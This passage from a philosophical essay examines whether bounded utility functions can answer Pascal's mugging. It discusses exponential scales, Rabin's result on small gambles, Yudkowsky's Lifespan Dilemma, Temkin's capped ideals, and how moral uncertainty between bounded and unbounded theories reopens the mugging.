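| 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 trillion lives | 100 billion lives |
| 10⁻¹² | 1 billion | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁹ | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 10 |

A middle range of scales therefore works against Bostrom's mugger. If the agent wants groups of ten billion to count almost in full, that range runs only from about a trillion lives to ten trillion. If she found the mugger ten times as credible, only a scale of about a trillion would work, and if she found him a hundred times as credible, no scale would. A bound that rules out one-in-a-million long shots at this price must make the second thousand lives count much less than the first.

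The range is different for choices about the whole future of humanity. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper about how best to improve the long-term future, considers whether a ceiling on value could make nearly all futures in which humanity flourishes about equally good. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most such futures to come close to it, but high enough that the world isn't close to it already, or the future could add little value.

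It also matters what the bound applies to. A large background population can make a bounded function behave almost like a plain count of lives. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) therefore concludes that a bound matching common intuitions has to be low and apply to the difference humanity makes. Such a bound can violate stochastic dominance.

### Small gambles are a poor guide

We can't locate the bound by measuring how cautious a person is in ordinary gambles and extending her utility curve from there. The economist Matthew Rabin showed why in *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory* (2000). Suppose someone would turn down a fair coin toss that would cost her 10 dollars or win her 11, however rich she was. If she maximises expected utility, she must also turn down any fair coin toss that could cost her 100 dollars, no matter how much she could win.

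Roughly, since she refuses the small bet, gaining 11 dollars would add less utility than losing 10 would take away. Her utility function is concave, so a dollar at the top of this 21-dollar stretch adds at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. She would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, so the same is true of every 21-dollar stretch. After 100 such stretches, or 2,100 dollars, a further dollar adds less than 1/13,000 as much as one does now.

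The gains therefore form a geometric series, and all the money in the world is worth at most 21 × 11 = 231 dollars, at the value a dollar has to her now. Each 21 dollars she loses hurts at least a tenth more than the last, so by the time she has lost 168 dollars, she has lost more utility than any prize could add. Rabin's more exact calculation lowers this figure to 100 dollars.

The same happens with lives. Suppose the head of a rescue service would always refuse a fair coin toss between saving 11 more people and saving 10 fewer. If her utility function is exponential, its scale can be at most about 110 lives, and she would refuse to risk 77 lives for an even chance of saving everyone on Earth. At a scale of ten billion lives, she would accept a coin toss between losing ten lives and gaining ten lives plus 26 seconds of happiness.

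So a bound at any defensible scale has no noticeable effect on how an agent treats small gambles. If people are noticeably cautious about small gambles, something else must explain it, and economists often point to a dislike of losses as such. An agent could avoid Rabin's conclusion by applying her utility function separately to the gains and losses in each gamble, but then she would again be counting only the difference she makes.

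### Reading the bound off larger choices

Choices with larger stakes reveal more about a person's bound, because they can show the probability below which she refuses a gamble however many lives it could save. If she would give up saving one life for certain in exchange for any chance above one in a million of saving a large enough number, but for no chance below that, her utility ceiling is a million times the utility of saving one life.

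This method works only if her answers are consistent. Someone who won't let one person die for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving any number of others has a utility bound of at most a billion times the value of saving the first life. With an exponential function, she must then prefer saving a billion people for certain to a 70% chance of saving two billion. If she would rather take the gamble, she has to give up one of the two judgments, and the method doesn't determine which.

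People's choices about their own lives often suggest a very low ceiling. Forethought reports from informal polls that people are generally unwilling to accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. If we take this answer at face value and count immediate death as zero, the life they already expect is worth at least half the ceiling. Someone with 15,000 days left, each worth the same to her, would refuse to give up one of them for any promised reward with a probability below one in 15,000. Forethought warns that a plain desire not to die may distort the answers. The polls also concern people's own lives, so they provide little evidence about how the value of strangers' lives adds up.

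### Imagining ever better utopias

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* relies on the impression that improvements to an imagined utopia shrink towards an optimum. For someone who valued only the number of paper clips in the universe, adding more would always make the world better, and the gains would never shrink. Its author is also not inclined to care about further people once their number far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe.

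This impression doesn't establish a ceiling, because someone with an unbounded logarithmic utility function would have it too. The author may also have stopped thinking of improvements while more were still possible. If we take the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10⁸⁰, as the scale, the refusal threshold for 0.001 lives is 10⁻⁸³, so Pascal would hand over his wallet.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a further reason for doubt. A person often thinks her life would be almost perfect if only she had some particular thing, then gets it and finds plenty still to improve. They suspect that something similar happens when we imagine a near-perfect society. Once people got used to living in it, they might see how much better things could still be. But Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people could also be content with a future that falls far short of what was possible.

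Forethought's version of the exercise asks for a choice between gambles, which is more informative than a feeling that further improvements matter less. In its "common-sense utopia", a hundred billion wonderfully happy people are alive at any time, and war and needless suffering have ended. Forethought's researchers say that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify giving up a guarantee of this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

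If extinction counts as zero, this judgment implies that the utopia has at least a thousandth of the highest possible utility. Suppose it lasts a million years and people live for a century, so it contains 10¹⁵ lives. The scale of an exponential utility function can then be at most about 10¹⁸ lives. At that limit, the refusal threshold for 0.001 lives is 10⁻²¹, which is too low to protect Pascal, so someone can share this intuition about utopia and still pay the mugger.

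A much lower ceiling creates a different problem if suffering has no floor. Forethought estimates that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia around one star is already near the ceiling, the worst possible future is more than 10²² times as far below zero as the best is above it. Anyone who gives that worst future more than about a one-in-10²² chance would have to think that humanity's survival is bad in expectation.

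### Yudkowsky and the endless supply of fun

Yudkowsky doubts that the value of improvements fades at all, at least for a single life. In *The Lifespan Dilemma*, a powerful being called Omega has given you an 80% chance of living for 10^(10¹⁰) years and a 20% chance of dying within an hour. For a penny, Omega will raise the lifespan from L years to 10^L years and multiply your chance of getting it by 0.999999. Omega then repeats the offer for free. Someone who accepts about 2.3 billion times ends up with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of an unimaginably long life.

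The trades resemble the devil's, but each one exponentiates the lifespan instead of multiplying it by ten. Even someone who thinks that the value of life grows only with the logarithm of its length would accept them, since the first trade raises that logarithm from ten billion to 10^(10¹⁰). An agent with a ceiling refuses the first trade, even if she values an endless life at 10³⁰ times its first year, because she is already within a millionth of her ceiling.

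Yudkowsky finds this refusal hard to accept for several reasons. He thinks a person would never run out of new things to learn and enjoy, so even after 10^(10¹⁰) years she would regret all the experiences she had missed. With exponentially more computing power, she could also explore every possible mind of a given size instead of being only one of them. And, as with the devil's trades, anyone who won't accept every trade must refuse some particular one.

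In a comment on LessWrong, he made a stronger claim. He would not prefer an 80.0001% chance of living *N* years to an 80% chance of living for ever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (10 to the power of a googol, which is 10¹⁰⁰), for any finite *N*. A bounded function can't represent this preference if the utility of ever longer lives approaches that of living for ever. For large enough *N*, living *N* years is almost as good as living for ever, so the small loss on the 80% chance is outweighed by the gain from living *N* years rather than a googolplex in the remaining 0.0001%.

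These are good reasons to think that extra life would stay worth having, but a bound allows that. They don't show that each new experience adds as much as the ones before it, or that the total has no limit. Yudkowsky credits the underlying argument to Wei Dai, who meant it as an objection to unbounded utility, and ends by saying that the dilemma confuses him.

### Capped ideals

The philosopher Larry Temkin argues for a ceiling in *Rethinking the Good* (2012) without appealing to muggers or small probabilities. The book's main theme, according to Richard Kraut's review, is how we trade quality against quantity. Many people think the amount of pain or the number of victims matters but isn't all that matters.

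Temkin sketches a model in which the goodness of an outcome depends on several ideals, such as utility and equality, and each ideal can contribute only up to a cap. He compares it to gymnastics scoring, where ever greater brilliance in one respect could not make up for a poor performance in another. An enormous population whose lives are barely worth living might get full marks for total utility but low marks for everything else, and so could be worse than a smaller population that did well in every respect. The model therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

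Other ideals matter besides happiness, and no amount of happiness can stand in for them. This explains why more of a good thing should eventually count for less, which the mugging alone does not explain. If every ideal has a cap, the mugger's promised happy days can add only a limited amount to the value of the world. If any ideal lacks a cap, he can promise more of that ideal instead.

The model does not determine where the caps should be. Even if total utility could contribute at most 40 points out of 100, someone would still have to decide how many happy lives are worth 39. A strict cap also has a serious drawback, because once utility reaches it, a slight gain in equality outweighs the loss of any number of happy lives, as long as enough remain to keep utility there. A curve that approaches its cap without reaching it makes this problem less extreme but doesn't remove it. Temkin presents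 the model as a sketch and concedes that some cases Beckstead raised against it are at least as counterintuitive as the ones it was meant to handle.

### Leaving the bound vague

An agent may not need an exact bound. Suppose she thinks only that her scale is somewhere between ten billion and a trillion lives. The probability below which she refuses to give up the equivalent of 0.001 lives is then somewhere between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹³. Anywhere in that range, she refuses Bostrom's mugger, whom she gives a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, and pays someone she gives a 10⁻¹² chance if he promises enough. Her answer is unsettled only for probabilities between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹³.

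One commenter on *The Lifespan Dilemma* advises refusing some arbitrary step, arguing that human motives don't form a consistent whole and people will have to draw many arbitrary lines. This is reasonable advice about exactly where to stop within a range. But the range itself needs a justification, because someone whose range ran from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ lives would always pay the mugger.

### Is the cap ad hoc?

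A claim is ad hoc if someone adopts it only to get the answer they want. Pascal is sure that he shouldn't pay, so he picks a bound on utility low enough to let him refuse. If he had found the mugger more credible, he would have picked a lower one. But the bound is supposed to reflect the value of happy lives, and nothing about the millionth happy life explains why it should count for less than the first. The millionth person enjoys her life just as much and would lose just as much by dying.

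One commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* asks why further happy lives should add less, other than to let us escape the mugger. The same commenter suggests that the bound may be correcting the wrong thing, because the problem with paying the mugger seems to be the tiny probability, not the size of the prize. Someone could think that saving a billion lives for certain is a thousand times as good as saving a million, and still give almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion.

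Tarsney objects similarly to a flat cap on value, on which no outcome is better than a trillion people living long, happy lives. He thinks we must settle how good outcomes are before we ask how to rank gambles, so it would be strange to deny, just to simplify decision theory, that saving a life makes the world better. He suggests that someone who wants such a cap should instead say that outcomes above it still differ in value, but that the differences don't matter for choices under risk. He doesn't find this plausible either.

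One reply is that the axioms and the money pumps support boundedness independently of Pascal's mugging, so the existence of a bound isn't ad hoc. But those arguments allow a bound of any height, and Pascal needs one low enough for him to refuse the mugger.

A different reply relies on the view that utility only describes preferences. If Pascal would turn down every promise at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, his utility was already bounded before he met the mugger, and his refusal is evidence of where the bound lies. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objects for a similar reason to the idea that units of utility lose value, since utility is the unit in which value is measured.

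This reply also addresses another commenter's worry that someone approaching the maximum would suffer "utility death", caring less and less about each new thing until nothing mattered. An agent close to her ceiling can enjoy a new experience as much as ever and always choose it over nothing, because having high utility is different from feeling that she has had enough. But she won't risk much of what she has to get it.

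But someone could still ask why Pascal should have those preferences. When only his own life is at stake, he can answer that they need no further explanation. A person who would rather keep a good life than gamble it on a vastly longer one doesn't have to prove that the millionth year is worth less than the first, any more than she has to justify preferring the sea to the mountains. This fully answers the charge that the bound is ad hoc, provided her preferences are consistent. Someone who wants each of Omega's trades but not the result of all of them has inconsistent preferences and has to revise some of them, which she could do by adopting a bound.

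In ethics, an agent deciding whether to save other people can't justify a bound just by saying that she cares less about the trillionth person. That describes her attitude but gives that person no reason to accept it. She could argue that value itself is capped, using a theory like Temkin's, on which other ideals limit how much value additional people can add. Or she could accept that every life adds the same value and defend risk aversion about the total. The axioms give this second defence some support, but they don't determine which scale she should use.

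She could still choose the scale by testing candidates against many cases and keeping the one that best fits her considered judgments, as philosophers often do with moral principles. This method is respectable and makes the bound less arbitrary than one picked for a single case. But if her certainty that Pascal shouldn't pay is one of the judgments she uses to set the scale, she can't cite the scale as an independent reason for him to refuse.

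## What should someone do who is unsure whether value is bounded?

An agent who settled on her bound by weighing many cases should admit that she may be wrong, and the mugger can exploit that doubt. Suppose Pascal says that the value of happy lives has a ceiling, so no promise can be large enough. If Pascal isn't certain of this, there is some chance that every life counts in full, and the mugger only has to promise enough lives to outweigh Pascal's doubt about that as well as his doubt that the mugger will deliver.

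Suppose Pascal has 99.9% credence in a capped theory, on which the value of lives follows the exponential function with a scale of ten billion. He has 0.1% credence in an uncapped theory, on which every life adds the same amount. Suppose also that the first life has the same value on both theories, so we can measure everything in lives. The mugger asks for 0.001 lives, and Pascal's credence in his promise is 10⁻¹⁶. A promise of *N* lives is then worth at most

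0.999 × 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁰ + 0.001 × 10⁻¹⁶ × N

The first term, from the capped theory, is about a millionth of a life. The second grows with *N* and reaches the price when *N* is about ten quadrillion lives. Someone sure of the uncapped theory would pay for a promise of ten trillion lives, so Pascal's confidence in the cap only means that the mugger must promise a thousand times as many.

| Credence in the uncapped theory | Smallest promise that gets 0.001 lives from Pascal |
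|---|---|
| Certain | 10¹³ lives |
| 0.1% | 10¹⁶ |
| One in a billion | 10²² |
| One in 10¹⁰⁰ | 10¹¹³ |
| Zero | none is enough |

### Why a small credence is enough

This calculation assumes that Pascal averages the theories in proportion to his credences. Beckstead and Thomas reach the same conclusion from weaker assumptions. Beckstead and Thomas consider an agent who is unsure which theory of value is true and make three assumptions about her:

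- Each theory in which she has some credence ranks gambles with finitely many outcomes by expected utility, using its own utility function.
- She also ranks these gambles by expected utility, using a utility function of her own.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another on every theory in which she has some credence, she weakly prefers it. If it is also better on one of those theories, she strictly prefers it. They call this the Pareto assumption.

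A simple case shows why someone who is unsure can't have a bounded utility function. Suppose the capped theory is the truncated one, on which lives beyond 10 billion add nothing, and compare populations of 10, 20 and 30 billion good lives. All three are equally good on the capped theory, but 20 billion is better than 10 billion on the uncapped theory, so she must prefer 20 billion. A coin toss between 10 and 30 billion is exactly as good as 20 billion for certain on both theories, so she must be indifferent between them. Going from 20 to 30 billion therefore adds as much to her utility as going from 10 to 20 billion. The same holds for every further 10 billion lives, so her utility grows without limit.

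The general result is Harsanyi's theorem with theories in the place of people. The agent's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' functions, with every weight above zero:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If any one of the functions is unbounded, so is the sum, and the agent is fanatical.

Neither the case nor the theorem requires a common scale for the two theories. We need one only to work out how large the weights are, and so how much the mugger has to promise. The figure of ten quadrillion lives came from assuming that the first life has the same value on both theories. If a life on the uncapped theory counted for only a millionth as much, the mugger would have to promise 10²² lives, but at any exchange rate above zero some promise would be large enough to persuade Pascal.

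The argument has two limits. First, the Pareto assumption is most plausible when the agent's doubts about value are independent of her doubts about the facts. If she thought the capped theory's being true made the mugger more likely to be honest, the odds of a payoff would differ between the theories. Second, Beckstead and Thomas assume that everyone's theories count the payoff as good to some extent. If she had some credence in a theory on which extra lives were bad without limit, that theory could in rare cases exactly cancel the uncapped one.

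### Can she rule out every uncapped theory?

The simplest reply to the mugger is that Pascal's credence in unbounded value should be zero. Baker (2024) considers an argument for this in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. Perhaps a moral theory's scale of value is one that a person could fittingly adopt as her utility function. If every rational person's utility function is bounded, as the axioms seem to show, then the scale of every credible moral theory is bounded too.

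Baker replies that a morally uncertain agent can't rule out total utilitarianism, so she can't be sure that both premises are true. Valuing happy days at a constant rate also seems rationally permissible. This is a strong reply because it requires only a little doubt about the axioms. Theorems about infinite gambles may make someone 99.9% confident that value is bounded, but the remaining 0.1% is enough for the mugging to work.

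Another proposal is that an agent may ignore any possibility that she knows to be false, even if her credence in it is above zero. Pascal may well know that the man in front of him has no magic powers. But Baker doubts that anyone knows that every moral theory with enormous stakes is false. One such theory is longtermism, the view that many present choices matter enormously because they affect countless future people.

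Doubt about how high the bound is causes a milder version of the problem, because a small credence in a very high bound can determine what Pascal does. If he has 99% credence in a scale of ten billion lives and 1% in a scale of 10¹⁴, the average bound is about 10¹² lives. His threshold for 0.001 lives is then 10⁻¹⁵, so he still refuses the mugger. If the 1% is for a scale of 10²⁰ lives, the threshold is 10⁻²¹ and he pays.

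### Rescaling the theories

Baker argues mainly against the view that an agent should maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a moral theory is the strength of the moral reason to choose it, and the agent averages these scores, weighted by her credence in each theory. In one of Baker's examples, an agent could lie to avoid a trivial social awkwardness. She has one-third credence in Kantian ethics, on which telling the truth scores 10 and lying −100, and two-thirds in utilitarianism, on which telling the truth scores 1 and lying 2. Telling the truth has an expected score of 4 and lying −32, so she should tell the truth although she thinks lying is probably right. Most people want a theory of moral uncertainty to be sensitive to stakes in this way, but the mugger exploits this sensitivity.

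William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, who defend the view, also propose a method for theories that have no common scale. It rescales each theory's scores so that every theory has the same variance, a measure of spread, across the available options. Pascal has only two options, so after rescaling, the gap between paying and refusing is equally large on both theories, however many lives the mugger promises. With 99.9% credence in the capped theory, Pascal refuses. The method avoids Harsanyi's conclusion because the weights change with the options, so no single utility function describes all the agent's choices.

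The drawback of rescaling is that the size of the stakes no longer matters. Baker imagines someone who divides her credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of what we owe to the poor and Dudeism, a joke religion based on a film character, which teaches people to take it easy. She should surely spend much more of her time and money on the poor than on bowling, but rescaling gives both theories equal influence on her choice.

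Rescaling over all possible outcomes instead of the available options would keep the weights fixed. But an uncapped theory has no finite range, so fitting it into the same range as a capped theory would shrink the value it assigns to each life to zero. This amounts to giving the uncapped theory no credence.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) keeps a common scale for comparing moral theories but replaces the average of their scores. It treats theories like voters, formally defines fanaticism for rules that combine their scores, and proves that maximising expected choiceworthiness is fanatical. One alternative, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest scores before averaging. If the rule trims 5% of credence from each end, an uncapped theory with 0.1% credence has no influence, but one with 6% keeps 1% in the average, and a large enough promised value can still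 dominate the result. The other alternative chooses the option with the highest median score, so no theory with less than half the credence can dominate. But the median also ignores how much is at stake, so an agent with 51% credence that one option is slightly better and 49% credence that the other would save a million lives chooses the first.

### Capping the agent's own utility

A different solution is to accept every theory's scores but apply a bounded utility function to them before averaging. Baker illustrates this with a function that approaches 100 for very high scores and −100 for very low ones. The agent in this example is almost sure that a moderate theory is true.

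| | Score on the moderate theory (credence 99.999%) | Score on the extreme theory (credence 0.001%) | Average score | Average after the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 10 | 5 | 10 | 9.97 |
| Second option | 5 | 1,000,000 | 15 | 5 |

The cap stops the extreme theory from determining her choice, and she chooses the first option. She would do so even if the second had an infinite score on the extreme theory.

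Where Pascal applies such a cap matters a great deal. On the uncapped theory, the score for paying is the expected number of lives, which already accounts for the 10⁻¹⁶ chance that the mugger delivers. If he caps that score at ten billion lives, his 0.1% credence can still make paying worth up to ten million lives, so he pays once the promise is about as large as before. He would refuse only if the cap on scores were about one life.

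He does better to cap the utility of each possible outcome on each theory and then average over both kinds of uncertainty. The promise is then worth at most a millionth of a life, but this method violates the Pareto assumption. Suppose he applies the exponential function, with its scale of ten billion lives, to each theory's own values, and must choose between ten billion lives for certain and a 70% chance of a trillion. The gamble is better on both theories, since even on the capped theory any chance above about 63% makes it better. Yet he takes the certain lives, with an expected utility of 0.47 against 0.44, because capping the capped theory's values again makes him more cautious.

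Someone who accepts Continuity even for infinite gambles has a reason to accept violating the Pareto assumption. Her own utility must be bounded, so she has to violate Pareto if she has any credence in an uncapped theory. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that one could treat their result as an objection to using expected utility theory for uncertainty about values.

One of Baker's two objections to the cap is that it can hide large differences in stakes. Suppose an agent has 49% credence in a theory on which option A scores 100,000 and option B scores 0, and 51% credence in a theory on which A scores 0 and B scores 10,000. A seems better, but both high scores are so close to the cap that she chooses B.

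The other objection is that the agent should also be unsure whether a cap on her utility is the right response to moral uncertainty. In the table, the uncapped rule favours the second option by 5, and the capped rule favours the first by about 5. As the extreme theory's stakes rise, the uncapped rule's margin grows while the capped rule's scores hardly change. If she averages the two rules' scores, weighted by her credence in each rule, the extreme theory again determines her choice. She can avoid this by holding that the right decision rule applies to her whether or not she believes in it. Baker mentions this possibility without defending it.

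### Following the theory one finds most likely

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the view that an agent should follow the theory she has the most credence in. Pascal would therefore refuse the mugger, because he has the most credence in the capped theory. The view rejects both the Pareto assumption and expected utility theory as an account of moral uncertainty.

My Favourite Theory is as insensitive to stakes as the median rule. Gustafsson also argues, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, that it sometimes leads to a sequence of choices with lower expected moral value than another available sequence on every theory in which the agent has any credence. The same problem affects variance normalisation and other methods that avoid comparing value across theories.

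For example, suppose an agent has equal credence in the capped and uncapped theories and is about to hear an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. She will then be offered a deal that is slightly good on whichever theory the argument favours and worse on the other. Each theory's values are in its own units.

| | Argument favours the capped theory | Argument favours the uncapped theory |
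|---|---|---|
| Value of the deal on the capped theory | +1 | −3 |
| Value of the deal on the uncapped theory | −3 | +1 |

Suppose the argument is 60% likely to favour whichever theory is true. If she follows her favourite theory, she accepts the deal whichever theory the argument favours. The expected value of doing this is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on each theory, so she would do better on both by rejecting every deal, and this comparison doesn't require a common scale.

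### Refusing to compare theories

An agent could deny that value on a bounded theory can be compared with value on an unbounded one. She then has no basis for calculating that Pascal should hand over his wallet once the mugger offers ten quadrillion lives. But Beckstead and Thomas's argument makes no such comparison, so to answer it she also has to give up one of their assumptions.

The most natural assumption to give up is that someone unsure whether value is bounded can always rank her options. She could prefer one gamble to another only if it is better on some theory she takes seriously and at least as good on all of them, and otherwise have no preference. Pascal may then keep his wallet, but he may also hand it over. If she treated every conflict between theories this way, even 99.9% confidence in one of them would not help her choose. She would have no basis for choosing between ten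 billion lives for certain and a 45% chance of a trillion, because the bounded and unbounded theories rank them differently.

### The debate online

A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the case for fanaticism in a post of 10 December 2025. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, asks us to imagine being 50% confident that value is bounded and choosing between three deals:

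- A gives 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- B gives 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- C gives a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

B seems better than A, because it is hard to see why the existence of a bound should affect how much a given quantity of value matters. C is better than B for someone who maximises expected value, since both pay out only if value is unbounded. By transitivity, C is better than A. The argument also works with a finite prize of more than 10¹¹⁰ units.

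The difference between a cap on value and a cap on utility matters here, though the post treats them as the same. Someone who thinks value adds up without limit but is risk-averse about the total would reject the step from B to C. The post tries to cover such people by dividing credence among theories of risk as well as theories of value. This is Baker's problem of the agent who is unsure of her own decision rule, and one can give the same reply, that the correct rule applies regardless of her doubts.

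Michael O'Connor objected the next day that value isn't something we can count, like apples, and that even if each theory could put numbers on it, nothing gives all theories the same scale. The first objection applies equally to bounded utility functions, which also put numbers on outcomes. On 12 December, Bentham's Bulldog answered the second. The argument doesn't need a shared unit, only a judgment that some outcome on one theory is clearly better than some outcome on another. For example, creating 10,000 happy people if value is bounded is less good than creating ten trillion if it is unbounded. (The reply has "suffering people" in the second case, which must be a slip.)

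This answer is right that one such judgment is enough. But that judgment sets an exchange rate between the theories, so someone who denies that one exists will reject it. The Pareto assumption is a better reply to her, because it only requires her to agree with her theories when they don't conflict.

### Doubt about one's own preferences

The mugger's reply is strongest when the agent is unsure of a moral fact. If there is a truth about whether the trillionth life matters as much as the first, she can't change it by preferring a cap on value, and the people she might fail to help can reasonably ask how sure she is that value is bounded.

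If only Pascal's own life is at stake and utility just describes his preferences, it is less clear what he could be wrong about. If he would refuse every promise at odds of one in 10 quadrillion, no unbounded function describes his choices, even though the mugger may say there is a 0.1% chance that his real utility function is unbounded.

Someone who is unsure of the details of his utility function can treat this doubt as part of his preferences. If he is undecided between a ceiling of a million happy days and one of 100 million, he can average the two functions and act on a ceiling of 50.5 million. The average has to be bounded for the defence to work. If he finds that he gives some weight to an unbounded function, his preferences were never bounded, and he should expect to pay the mugger. But he decides how much weight to give that function, and he may give it none.

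Bentham's Bulldog replies that people can be mistaken about what they fundamentally care about, because irrelevant features distract them. This reply has some force, since Pascal may refuse only because he can't imagine 10¹⁸ days, and he may think he would see things differently after long reflection. Bentham's Bulldog adds that people might also be wrong to think morality is only a matter of preference. That brings back doubt about a moral fact, but it doesn't affect a choice that concerns only Pascal's own days.

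Pascal's suspicion that he would have unbounded preferences on reflection is a prediction about a future or idealised version of himself, and expected utility theory doesn't require him to defer to that person. If he does defer, he is in the same position as someone unsure of a moral fact, and a small chance that his reflective self has unbounded preferences is enough for the mugging to succeed. If he instead acts on his present, bounded preferences, he can accept that there is such a chance and still keep his wallet.
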